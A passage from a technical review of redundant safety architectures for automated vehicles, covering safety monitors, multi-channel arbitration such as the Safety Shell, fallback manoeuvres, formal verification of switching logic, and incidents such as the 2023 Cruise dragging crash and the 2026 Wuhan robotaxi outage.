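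The newer data are less useful for this question. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) used a clustering program to group the 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports. Wrong predictions that led to a poor motion plan accounted for 1,926 of them, or 29%. That suggests insufficiencies were still common, but Ward's categories do not separate them from faults. Companies also reuse their own stock phrases, so the 6,584 disengagements have only 312 different descriptions, and one company's wording can shift the totals considerably.

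*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a press release from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, covers the twelve months to November 2025 and states that the underlying reports are not designed for comparing companies. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog notes that miles per disengagement at Nuro, a maker of automated vehicles, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. This rate does not show whether the cars got worse, the routes got harder or the drivers got more cautious.

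California has since dropped the disengagement reports. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary takeovers. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the rules in force since 28 April 2026. Companies now report takeovers that follow a system failure, along with hard braking and several other events. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. A missed pedestrian may not count, since nothing has malfunctioned. Braking for a ghost object could be reported if it exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second on a faster road. The public may now learn less about how often healthy systems misperceive the road.

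### From one world model to three

The simplest monitor has no perception of its own and checks whether the planned path is safe in the nominal channel's world model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in its basic form works this way. If the nominal channel has detected a pedestrian but the planned path would still hit them, the monitor rejects the path, and in some versions it returns the reason so that the planner can try again. If the pedestrian is missing from the world model, the monitor accepts the path. The monitor adds no false detections because it adds no sensors. However, it may have no alternative to a rejected path, and *The Safety Shell* considers such designs more suitable for slow vehicles in controlled surroundings.

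A monitor with its own world model can catch a pedestrian that the nominal channel misses. It checks the nominal path against the objects its own sensors detect, and if the path would hit one, the selector switches to a fallback, typically hard braking. But a false detection by the monitor can also trigger the fallback. The car then brakes hard in an empty lane, and the driver behind has to react in time.

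Comparing the two world models directly can reveal a disagreement earlier, before an object is in the way. For example, if the nominal channel has missed a pedestrian on the pavement, the monitor can detect the difference before the person steps into the road. *The Safety Shell* classes the supervisor of Törngren and colleagues as one that makes this comparison, because the supervisor receives the nominal channel's object list.

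Two different perception systems disagree all the time. One may report a parked van as 20 centimetres longer than the other does, pick up a distant cyclist half a second earlier, or detect an object that isn't there in a field beside the road. If each such difference triggers the fallback, the car will keep stopping for discrepancies that endanger nobody. Engineers can widen the tolerances, but they then lose some of the early warning.

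Mehmed and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most of these stops. *The Safety Shell* calls it the fused world model. The nominal planner may use only the space that both channels classify as free. The pedestrian whom the cameras missed occupies space in the safety channel's world model, so the nominal planner slows down or steers around them with its full range of manoeuvres. It responds to the ghost the same way. The car may detour around an empty patch of road, but it does not make an emergency stop.

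Because the car avoids any object that either channel reports, every false object takes away some space and makes the car drive more cautiously. In a narrow street, one false object may still block the whole lane. The two perception systems also have to be compatible, which tempts developers to build them jointly and so weakens their independence. Fusing free space is harder when the channels agree on where another car is but not on where it is going, and the published design does not resolve that case. The method also does not correct a planner that chooses a dangerous path through correctly perceived traffic, so the car still needs the fallback for such errors.

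Another option is to add two world models but keep one planner. In a design connected with Mobileye's redundant perception, the monitor checks the nominal commands against the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in all three world models. If any model shows a violation, the monitor replaces the command with a prescribed response, such as braking at a set rate. This protects the pedestrian even if the cameras and one of the other two systems miss them. But a ghost in either of the added world models is enough to make the car brake. The car can also stop behind a pedestrian who keeps walking in the lane, but it has no second planner to find a way around them if the nominal planner still doesn't register them.

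### How the Safety Shell chooses a path

*The Safety Shell*, by Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, describes a different architecture, in which each channel has its own world model and planner and can continue the journey by itself. An arbiter does the selector's job by testing every planned path against every world model, which means four tests for two channels and nine for three.

Each test estimates the risk at successive moments in the near future:

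R_ij(τ) = Σ_E P_E,ij(τ) · S_E,ij(τ)

Here *j* is the channel that planned the path, and *i* is the channel whose world model the arbiter uses to test it. *P* is the probability that an adverse event *E*, such as a collision or leaving the lane, happens a time *τ* ahead, and *S* is its severity. The arbiter multiplies *P* by *S* for each event and adds up the results. It estimates probability from familiar measures such as the time to collision, and severity from the expected impact speed. In the simulations, a collision had a severity between 1 and 2, and a risk of 0.25 or more counted as unreasonable. A collision of severity 1.5 would reach that threshold at a probability of about 17%.

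An unreasonable risk three seconds ahead does not require immediate action, so the arbiter calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car could stay on its present path and still avoid all unreasonable risk with an emergency manoeuvre. In the published version, that manoeuvre is hard braking along the planned path.

For simplicity, suppose the missed pedestrian is standing still 40 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second, and braking at 8 m/s² it needs 12 metres to stop. It can drive another 28 metres before it has to brake, so the last safe intervention time is 2 seconds.

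Three rules then determine which channel drives. The times are those used in the simulations.

1. **Preferred channel.** Engineers rank the channels in advance, for example by comfort. If a channel that ranks above the current one has a safe path, the arbiter switches to it, but not within two seconds of the previous switch. A path counts as safe if its last safe intervention time is at least 1.9 seconds.
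2. **Safe alternative.** Each channel has a consideration time, which is longer for channels with a higher rank. If the time left on the current path drops to another channel's consideration time, and that channel's path is safe, the arbiter switches to it.
3. **Emergency path.** If no alternative qualifies and only 0.4 seconds are left, the car brakes hard.

If none of the rules applies, the current channel keeps driving. In the example, suppose channel 1 is the nominal channel that has missed the pedestrian, and channel 2 has a consideration time of 1.5 seconds. Half a second passes before the arbiter switches to channel 2. The pedestrian is then 33 metres away, and the car can stop with no margin by braking at about 3 m/s². If channel 2 had no safe path either, emergency braking would begin less than 18 metres from the pedestrian.

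That half second gives channel 1 time to detect the person it missed and channel 2 time to drop a ghost object. If the ghost disappears in time, the passengers notice nothing. If it stays, the arbiter switches to channel 2, which can plan a path around it. That path is also free in channel 1's world model.

Engineers can estimate a channel's consideration time from how hard they are willing to let it brake:

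t = (1/v) · (v²/2a − v²/2a_max)

The time a channel needs depends on the car's speed, the channel's braking limit and how hard the emergency manoeuvre brakes. At 20 m/s, with emergency braking at 8 m/s², a channel limited to 3.5 m/s² needs about 1.6 seconds, and one limited to 4.5 m/s² needs about 1 second. A channel that tends to report objects that aren't there should get a short time, so that it has longer to correct itself. The arbiter can also lower a channel's rank if its paths have often been unsafe lately, though the simulations were too short to use this.

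### Simulated misses and ghosts

Hanselaar and colleagues compared six designs in simulation: a single channel without a monitor, a monitor with its own world model, fused free space, the design with two extra world models, and the Safety Shell with two and with three channels. The ten tests included missed objects, wrongly located objects, ghost objects, wrong predictions and dangerous paths, at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. A journey counted as completed if the car reached its goal in reasonable time.

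The next table shows the results for two missed objects, a pedestrian in the lane and an oncoming vehicle at a junction, and for a ghost pedestrian in the lane. The ghost appeared only in the second channel, so there is no ghost result for the single channel.

| Design | One channel misses: collisions | One channel misses: completed | Two channels miss: collisions | Two channels miss: completed | Ghost: completed | Ghost: average peak braking |
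|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Monitor with own world model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Fused free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.6 m/s² |
| Two extra world models | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |

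If only the nominal channel misses the object, any second world model prevents the collision, and the designs differ in whether the journey continues. If both channels of a two-channel design miss it, the car crashes every time, whichever arbiter it uses, so the Safety Shell has no advantage over a plain monitor. Preventing that crash requires a third world model that contains the object.

The Safety Shell has an advantage over fused free space when the nominal channel perceives everything correctly but plans a dangerous path. In tests of this case, both avoided every collision, but the Safety Shell completed every journey by switching planners, while the car with fused free space had to use its fallback and completed none.

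In another test, the first channel missed a pedestrian and the second missed a car in the next lane, so each channel could classify the other's path as dangerous. Every design with a second world model avoided a collision. The two-channel Safety Shell braked hard, let the other car pass and then overtook the pedestrian. Fused free space gave a more comfortable ride because its planner took both objects into account from the start.

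The researchers also had the second channel detect the object late, between 0.1 and 1.1 seconds before the impact. All the two-channel designs then had some collisions, but earlier detection led to fewer. The two-channel Safety Shell did better than the plain monitor because it could brake along the second channel's path, which already led around the object.

Some of these percentages depend more on each design's rules than on the driving. The plain monitor completed no journeys because its published description includes no way to return to the nominal channel after a takeover. Adding one would raise its score. The risk threshold reflects the experimenter's judgement of what is unreasonable. Apart from the errors that the team inserted, all world models were equally accurate. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours the safety channels, whose world models are normally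 simpler. The tests show how each design handles a given error, but not how often a real safety channel would make one.

The architecture itself still has two open problems. On a crowded street, the world models may together contain so many real and false objects that the car finds no safe path and stays where it is. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest giving less weight to objects that are less certain, or asking a remote operator once the car has stopped. There is also no way to measure how different two channels are, so nobody can predict how often both will miss the same pedestrian.

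### Daruma and a test of three driving programs

Fu and colleagues generalise the idea in a design pattern called Daruma. It compares the channels and combines the result with ordinary fault detection into one safety score per channel. An arbiter then picks a channel that is safe enough, also considering comfort and efficiency. The comparison can use the Safety Shell's risk calculation, for example, or overlay the channels' paths and world models to look for overlaps. If two different paths are both free in the overlay, the disagreement does not matter.

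Daruma can also take into account how far the channels agree, but Fu and colleagues warn against a simple majority vote. In their example, a child is crossing the road, two channels plan to drive on, and one correctly plans to stop. Testing each path against each world model would expose the danger, because at least one world model includes the child. The same applies to traffic rules. If one channel plans to stop and reports a red light as the reason, a channel that plans to accelerate gets a low safety score.

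The pattern assumes that different channels fail at different moments. To test this, the team ran three existing driving programs through the same simulated traffic at a crossroads: Baidu's Apollo, which is for city driving; a car-park version of Autoware.Auto; and openpilot, a driver-assistance program for motorways. All eleven scenarios had clear weather and green lights. The table shows what each program got wrong.

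| Error | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ghost object | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position or size of an object | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong type of object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong prediction of an object's path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable space | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong position of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Apollo, which was made for city traffic, was the most capable of the three, but Autoware.Auto, which was made for parking, could sometimes correct it. Apollo detected one fast cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's route, while Autoware.Auto detected the cyclist on reaching the crossroads. In another scenario, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle in front, which could have led to needless braking, and Autoware.Auto estimated it correctly.

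The simulation was open-loop, meaning that a script drove the car straight ahead and none of the programs controlled it. The programs ran one after another on identical traffic. This made the comparison fair, but the simulation cannot show whether a switch to Autoware.Auto would have come in time to save the cyclist, or whether Autoware.Auto would have driven safely afterwards. The team has not tested the Daruma arbiter itself.

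The counts also need careful interpretation because two of the programs were working outside the conditions they were made for. Only Apollo displayed predictions, so only its prediction errors could be counted. In the standard set-up, Apollo also detected objects with its laser scanner alone, although it can combine the scanner with camera and radar. The result supports the hypothesis that errors do not always coincide, but eleven scenarios cannot establish how often they do.

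### Monitors for learned planners

Most of these designs assume that the nominal channel has a world model that a monitor can read. An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path, and it may not produce a list of objects. In that case the monitor cannot compare world models or reuse the nominal one, but it can still test the path against its own. A Safety Shell could also test an end-to-end channel's path this way, but it could not use that channel to check the other channels' paths.

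*Argus* (2025) presents such a monitor for end-to-end systems, which watches continuously for hazards, responds to them and is designed to return the car to normal driving quickly. The paper criticises earlier monitors that look for unusual input or low network confidence, because they are often impractical on a car's limited computers and detect hazards without dealing with them. It also objects to fallbacks that just park the car, because they do not keep it driving safely through the hazard.

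The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts where a command would lead. It rejects commands that would prevent the car from completing its mission, as well as those that would make it unsafe. After a rejection, the car follows its lane at reduced speed. The current version uses a rule-based planner, so the work is not yet evidence about learned planners.

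The recovery software in *AutoAgent0* checks a recovery path fully before the car starts on it, then applies narrower checks during the manoeuvre. If no path passes, the car brakes as a last resort, and this braking does not have to meet the standard applied to the paths. A falsely detected obstacle that blocks every candidate path would therefore trigger the response that is examined least.

Some newer planners write out their reasoning before they produce a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the path matches that text. If the planner writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian and then outputs a path at full speed, the monitor can flag the contradiction. But if the network has missed the pedestrian, the text describes a free lane and the path through it matches, so the monitor finds no contradiction. A monitor that reuses the nominal world model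 has the same limitation.

### Can a simple safety channel avoid false alarms?

One objection to giving a simple safety channel a veto is that the nominal channel has better sensors and larger networks, so it is usually right when the two disagree. The test of the three driving programs offers some support for this, since openpilot, the least capable in that setting, produced the most ghosts and the most misses.

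The problem is worse because real danger is rare. Suppose the nominal channel overlooks a person in its path once in 10,000 hours, and the safety channel raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. In 10,000 hours, the car brakes hard about 100 times for nothing and at most once for a real person. To have only one needless stop for each real one, the safety channel could raise only one false alarm in 10,000 hours, which is one in 360 million checks at ten checks per second.

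The usual reply is that the safety channel only has to judge correctly whether a collision is imminent, not interpret the whole scene. It can ignore a cyclist on the far pavement and brake for an obstacle in its path without identifying it. This is a much smaller task, and it rules out many false alarms. The safety channel also doesn't have to be better than the nominal channel overall. Autoware.Auto was the weaker program at the crossroads and still detected the cyclist first.

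This reply is weaker at higher speeds. With braking at 8 m/s² and 0.4 seconds to react, a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 83 metres from 120 km/h. A simple sensor system can reasonably be expected to detect something solid at 18 metres. At 83 metres, the system also has to work out whether the object is in this lane or the next one, perhaps around a bend, so it can no longer be as simple. If engineers require three further checks to rule out a brief false detection, the car travels another 4 metres at 50 km/h and 10 metres at 120 km/h before braking.

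A pedestrian 1.5 metres from the car's path, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, enters it one second later. At 50 km/h, the car has by then covered 14 of its 18 metres. A channel that reacts only to objects already in the path may be too late, but one that predicts who will step into the road takes on much of the difficulty that the simple design was meant to avoid.

The reply therefore works best for slow vehicles in towns. On a motorway, a safety channel needs its own long-range perception to react in time with few false alarms, which makes it more expensive and harder to verify. Fused free space and the Safety Shell make false alarms less disruptive, because the car often drives around the falsely detected obstacle instead of stopping for it. This still requires a free lane and a capable, working planner.

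## How does the vehicle reach a safe state after a takeover?

A takeover changes which channel drives, but the car is still moving. The fallback channel has to bring it to a minimal risk condition with whatever sensors, steering, brakes and power still work. Detecting the fault, switching channels and manoeuvring to a standstill all take time and distance.

### The time budget

Suppose the nominal channel fails at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to confirm the fault, and the selector takes 0.1 seconds to switch. The fallback then brakes at 4 m/s².

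| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Switching | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Braking to standstill | 7.5 s | 112.5 m |
| Total | 7.8 s | 121.5 m |

Braking accounts for most of the stopping distance. A monitor that took a full second to detect a fault would add only 24 metres. Fast detection matters mainly because a faulty channel can steer the car out of its lane before the takeover.

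ISO 26262 expresses this limit as the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The interval depends on the fault. If a car is 0.9 metres from the lane line and a faulty computer steers it towards the line, making it accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², the car reaches the line after 0.95 seconds. If the computer instead stops sending commands with the wheels straight at the start of a bend with a 1,000-metre radius, the car reaches the line after about 1.4 seconds. On a straight road, it could take much longer.

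The fallback must take over well before the interval ends, because the car is already moving sideways by then. If the fallback steers back equally hard, the car drifts the same distance again before the sideways motion stops. In the first example, the fallback has to take over within 0.67 seconds rather than 0.95. If it takes over after 0.3 seconds, as in the table, the car drifts 18 centimetres in total and stays in its lane.

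A second time limit applies after the takeover. ISO 26262 uses the term "emergency operation" for the driving between the takeover and the safe state, and engineers have to specify how long it can last without unreasonable risk. This limit may be seconds or minutes, depending on the manoeuvre.

### Four manoeuvres, from simplest to most capable

The more of the car still works, the better the place it can reach.

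| Manoeuvre | Sensing | Steering | Braking | Power and drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored braking path | Only the car's own speed and rotation | Enough to follow the path | Strong braking, with little fine control | Power for a few seconds |
| Stop in lane | Lane position and obstacles ahead | Small corrections | Adjustable braking | Power for about 10 seconds |
| Stop on the shoulder | Also traffic beside and behind, and a free shoulder | Full lane changes | Adjustable braking | Power for up to a minute, and some drive in slow traffic |
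| Drive to a safer place | Almost everything that normal driving needs | Full steering | Full braking, with a reserve | Power and drive for minutes |

A stored braking path is a last resort, because the car follows it blindly. If the car in the example brakes in a straight line on the bend of 1,000-metre radius, it ends up more than 6 metres to the side, well into another lane or off the road, so the stored path has to follow the bend. Even then, a heading error of one degree puts the car about 2 metres off the path by the time it stops. Braking at 8 m/s² halves that offset but gives the drivers behind less time to react.

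Stopping in lane removes the steering error but leaves the car in traffic. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane, about 400 must avoid the car during a 20-minute wait for help. Stopping on the shoulder avoids most of this danger, but the car must first cross the lanes in between, which a fallback without rear sensing cannot do safely.

After a takeover, the vehicle can drive on to an exit or a car park, although the remaining channel could fail on the way. If that channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that it fails during a four-minute drive is less than one in a million, so driving on is probably safer than standing in a fast lane for 20 minutes. This calculation does not hold if both failures could share a cause, such as overheating.

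Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used a similar scale. Cruise (2024), a regulatory filing that contains two commissioned investigation reports, lists five degraded states. In the mildest, the car finishes its shift. In the second, it completes the ride under stricter limits and returns to the depot. In the third, it stops at the side of the road. In the fourth, a secondary driving function slows the car gradually and steers it clear of places such as intersections. In the fifth, the car has completely lost its primary driving function and stops quickly in its lane.

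### Reaching the shoulder with weak steering

These manoeuvres assume that the steering and brakes respond as expected. In *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving*, Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023) examined a car that must reach the shoulder after its power steering has partly failed. Their design specifies the limp-home channel that Luo and colleagues left open in the Safety Channel pattern. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best steering and braking commands for the next few moments, based on a model of how the car moves.

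They first simulated a fault-free car in a line of three automated vehicles, with braking limited to 3.5 m/s². The car either braked as soon as it received the order to park or waited to brake until it had left its lane.

| Strategy | Time to stop | Distance | Time for the car behind to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 8.2 s | 118 m | 13.9 s |
| Brake after leaving the lane | 10.8 s | 191 m | 7.6 s |

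If the vehicle waits, it travels 73 metres further but disturbs the traffic behind much less. Lodder and colleagues recommend waiting where the surroundings allow, for instance where the shoulder is long enough.

They then halved the effect of every steering command. The controller still brought the car to the shoulder, though with more abrupt steering. When they gave the controller the size of the failure, it adjusted its model and steered more smoothly, and the remaining position error fell by up to a third.

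That error was under 0.013 millimetres, but it is weak evidence of how a real car would perform because the simulated vehicle obeyed nearly the same equations as the controller's model. The simulation also used a straight road, and the planned path ignored other traffic. The method assumes that a diagnosis has already measured the failure exactly. To compensate for the lost steering, the controller doubled the limits on its commands, which helps only if the damaged steering can still follow them. The result supports passing the diagnosis on to the fallback, but Lodder and colleagues had not yet tested the method in a vehicle.

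### What must be ready before the switch

The fallback has to be running before a fault occurs, because there isn't enough time to start it afterwards. In the two seconds that Stoffel's backup program took to become active, a car at 30 m/s would travel 60 metres. The fallback also needs several successive measurements to estimate how fast the surrounding vehicles are moving, so it has to track them throughout normal driving.

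The fallback's path must also be current. At 30 m/s, a path from one second ago starts 30 metres behind the car, and a vehicle in the next lane that is 5 m/s faster has since gained 5 metres on it. If the fallback updates its path ten times a second, the starting point is at most 3 metres behind the car. In *A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving*, vom Dorff, Böddeker and colleagues focus on this planning step. They propose a lightweight, distributed design with verifiable fail-safe path planning and without excessive redundancy, and apply it to a real traffic situation using simple prediction models.

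The selector must also avoid switching back and forth between channels. Suppose the minimum gap to the car in front is 79 metres, and a faulty nominal channel follows more closely than that. The fallback takes over and opens the gap to 80 metres. If the selector then returns control, the nominal channel closes the gap again, and the car keeps braking and accelerating. Switching is worse when it affects steering, because if one channel is heading for the shoulder and the other for the left lane, the car may end up between them.

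A higher threshold for returning to the nominal channel than for leaving it prevents some switching back and forth, as does a minimum time between switches, such as the Safety Shell's two seconds. For faults, the strongest solution is a latch, which keeps the failure on record even if its symptoms disappear. Cruise's filing defines a degraded state as the presence of "one or more latched failures".

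The reason for the takeover determines whether control may return to the nominal channel during the journey. If the channels briefly disagreed about a ghost object, control can return once they agree again, as in the Safety Shell. After a computer fault, the car should complete the manoeuvre, and a technician or a thorough self-test should clear the fault once the car has stopped. In the three most serious of Cruise's degraded states, a field team collected the car.

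### The Distributed Safety Mechanism

The Distributed Safety Mechanism, the design that grew out of the work on truck platoons, specifies in detail which manoeuvre follows which fault. Fu and colleagues describe it in their formally verified safety concept. It has a layer of driving software and three layers of monitoring:

- The function layer contains perception, planning and control. It runs in virtual machines, which are separate software compartments on a shared chip.
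- A sensor and function monitor in each virtual machine looks for late messages and values out of range. It also checks whether the car is still in its operational design domain. It needs only low integrity.
- A controller safety mechanism on each chip checks the hardware, the basic software and the monitors on that chip. It needs medium integrity.
- The vehicle safety mechanism runs on a separate computer and needs high integrity. It checks the main control computer, the data networks, the power supply and a set of dedicated safety sensors, and it can cut the power to the other computers.

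The vehicle safety mechanism and the main control computer also check each other by sending questions with known answers, which is a stricter test than a heartbeat.

The car has three channels. The nominal channel has the full set of functions. The safety channel uses simpler algorithms, fewer sensors and its own network. The emergency channel has no sensors at all and can only brake. Four degraded modes determine which of them drives after a fault:

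| Mode | Trigger | Channel in control | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Fault in the safety channel | Nominal | Drive to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort Stop | Fault in the nominal channel, or leaving the operational design domain | Safety | Pull over gently |
| Safe Stop | Fault in the main control computer's safety mechanism or the primary network | Safety | Pull over quickly or stop in lane |
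| Emergency Stop | A further fault during a Detour or Comfort Stop | Emergency | Brake blindly as fast as possible |

Before a Safe Stop, the vehicle safety mechanism switches off the main control computer so that the computer cannot send competing commands. The policy includes no way to return to normal driving.

Fu and colleagues give an example with three faults in a row. A sensor fails, and then the monitor responsible for detecting that fault fails before it can report it. The controller safety mechanism detects that the monitor has failed and shuts down its virtual machine, and the safety channel begins a Comfort Stop. Then the vehicle safety mechanism also fails, and the main control computer brakes the car through the emergency channel.

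Detour is the most debatable mode. Törngren and colleagues require the car to stop when its supervisor fails, whereas in the Distributed Safety Mechanism it drives on with only blind braking as a backup. If the repair shop is 20 minutes away by motorway, a second fault on the way could leave the car stationary in a fast lane. But most such journeys end at the repair shop without blocking traffic.

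### What the proof covers

Fu and colleagues modelled every component as a state machine, a list of conditions and the events that lead from one to another. They used mCRL2, a language and set of tools for model checking, in which a program works through every state that the model can reach. They proved five requirements:

1. The system never reaches a deadlock, a state in which nothing further can happen.
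2. Exactly one component that is not faulty is always in control of the vehicle.
3. Normal driving always changes to Detour, Comfort Stop or Safe Stop when necessary.
4. Detour changes to Emergency Stop when necessary.
5. Comfort Stop changes to Safe Stop or Emergency Stop when necessary.

They wrote each requirement as a logical formula. The first is the shortest:

[true*]⟨true⟩true

The part in square brackets means "after every possible sequence of steps", and the rest means "at least one more step is possible".

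The check found a deadlock that a test drive would probably have missed. Finding it took more than ten days of computing, on an early version of the model whose network could hold up to three waiting messages. The vehicle safety mechanism had filled the network with reports of a faulty sensor while the main control computer was trying to send the Detour command over it. The same model had passed every check when the network could hold only one or two messages. Fu and colleagues corrected the fault by letting the control computer receive reports while its own command was waiting. The final model has more than a billion states and satisfies all five requirements.

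The proof applies to the switching logic under strong assumptions. It assumes that every fault is permanent and detected, that transitions between modes take no time, and that the power supply and secondary network never fail. The model also includes only combinations of faults that leave some degraded mode available. The proof therefore does not cover an undetected sensor error or a missed pedestrian.

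The model also omits the vehicle's motion. It treats the car as safe as soon as a Safe Stop or Emergency Stop begins, so it leaves out the 112.5 metres of braking in the time budget. Fu and colleagues name timing and temporary faults as future work. They report that an earlier version of the mechanism, tested on real computers connected to a driving simulator, detected single faults and stopped the vehicle safely when necessary. These tests provide some evidence for the parts the model omits, but only for one fault at a time.

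### When the manoeuvre itself causes the harm

All these designs assume that a completed manoeuvre leaves everyone safer. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how this assumption can be wrong. A Cruise robotaxi without passengers struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

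| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against a red signal while the robotaxi is accelerating towards it. |
| −4.7 s | She has crossed the robotaxi's lane and stops in the next one, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 s | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends its first braking and steering commands. |
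| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| +1.78 s | It comes to a stop. |
| +1.83 s | It starts moving again, with her underneath. |
| +5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a degraded state. |
| +8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi may not have been able to avoid the first impact and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. However, it calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact. Koopman stresses this second finding and adds that the robotaxi had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian without accounting for the possibility that they might collide.

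The second movement had two causes. The robotaxi's software worked out where the car had been hit from object positions recorded just before the impact. The laser scanners relevant to this step detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It therefore ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the position because of a labelling error in its map, so the car drove on.

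Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which caused a mismatch in wheel speeds, and a simple check for that mismatch triggered a stop. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

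A separate safety channel might not have helped, because with the same collision data and map it would have planned the same move to the side. A safeguard would have needed a different rule, one that keeps a car where it is when it has just hit something unidentified. Exponent says that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the vehicle wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone who might be under the car. In the San Francisco collision, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the robotaxi was already moving. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged a design in which the car moved aside so quickly.

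Cruise did not point out the dragging in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and judgement, and found no evidence that Cruise meant to mislead them. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

### When stopped cars block the road

Stopping in place can also cause harm, especially when many cars do it at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) quotes a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped, and reports that the police blamed a "system failure". According to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*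 (2026), there were no reported injuries, but some passengers were stranded for hours and online videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

The exact cause is unconfirmed. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping on the spot. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, although the service had resumed in some outer districts.

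If the commentary is right, the cars used a cruder manoeuvre than their condition required. Losing a data link does not disable a car's sensors or steering, so each car might still have reached the side of the road or a car park. The case also shows that assessing the manoeuvre one vehicle at a time misses the combined effect of many stops. One stopped car may be an acceptable risk, but a hundred stopped on main roads also hold up the police and the recovery crews who have to move them.

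A similar problem arose in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and Waymo's driverless cars stopped where they were, according to an industry source quoted by FintecDaily. The trigger was outside the vehicles, and a second onboard channel with the same rule for dark traffic lights would also have stopped them.

Robotaxis have repeatedly obstructed emergency services. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links new state rules to robotaxis that blocked first responders. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator identified a "pattern" of such interference by driverless vehicles. California will penalise companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies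 if their vehicles block first responders*). That limit allows for the short wait Koopman recommends after a collision, if remote staff respond as quickly as they did in San Francisco and can then get the car moved.

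## How do the designs compare in safety and availability?

A car that stops at the first sign of a fault is less likely to have a second one, but it also strands its passengers more often. In a 2026 paper, Drago and colleagues used mathematical models of a level 4 motorway system to compare the safety and availability of four designs. One design is AD-EYE, whose monitor checks the nominal channel but not the fallback. Another has three equal channels that vote. The other two combine a "doer" (the nominal channel), a "checker" (a monitor) and a fallback. A 2025 conference paper by an overlapping team had compared all the designs except AD-EYE. The 2026 paper adds AD-EYE, the average running time and the long-term outcome.

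### Three channels and a vote

In triple modular redundancy, three complete channels each turn sensor data into driving commands. Drago and colleagues modelled a version in which each channel runs different software, so that the channels are less likely to make the same mistake. Healthy channels then produce slightly different paths, so two simple voters working in parallel check for outputs that are similar enough. If two channels command the car to hold its lane at about 100 km/h and the third commands hard braking, the voters select the matching pair.

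If all three outputs differ, the voters pass nothing on and the car performs a stored manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop along a path planned earlier. The same happens if one channel is silent and the other two disagree. If only one channel is still sending, the voters pass on its output without checking it.

A faulty channel can also send different data to different receivers, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. According to *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010), aircraft systems with three channels cannot in general detect such a fault, but systems with four can identify the faulty channel.

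### One checker for both channels, or one each

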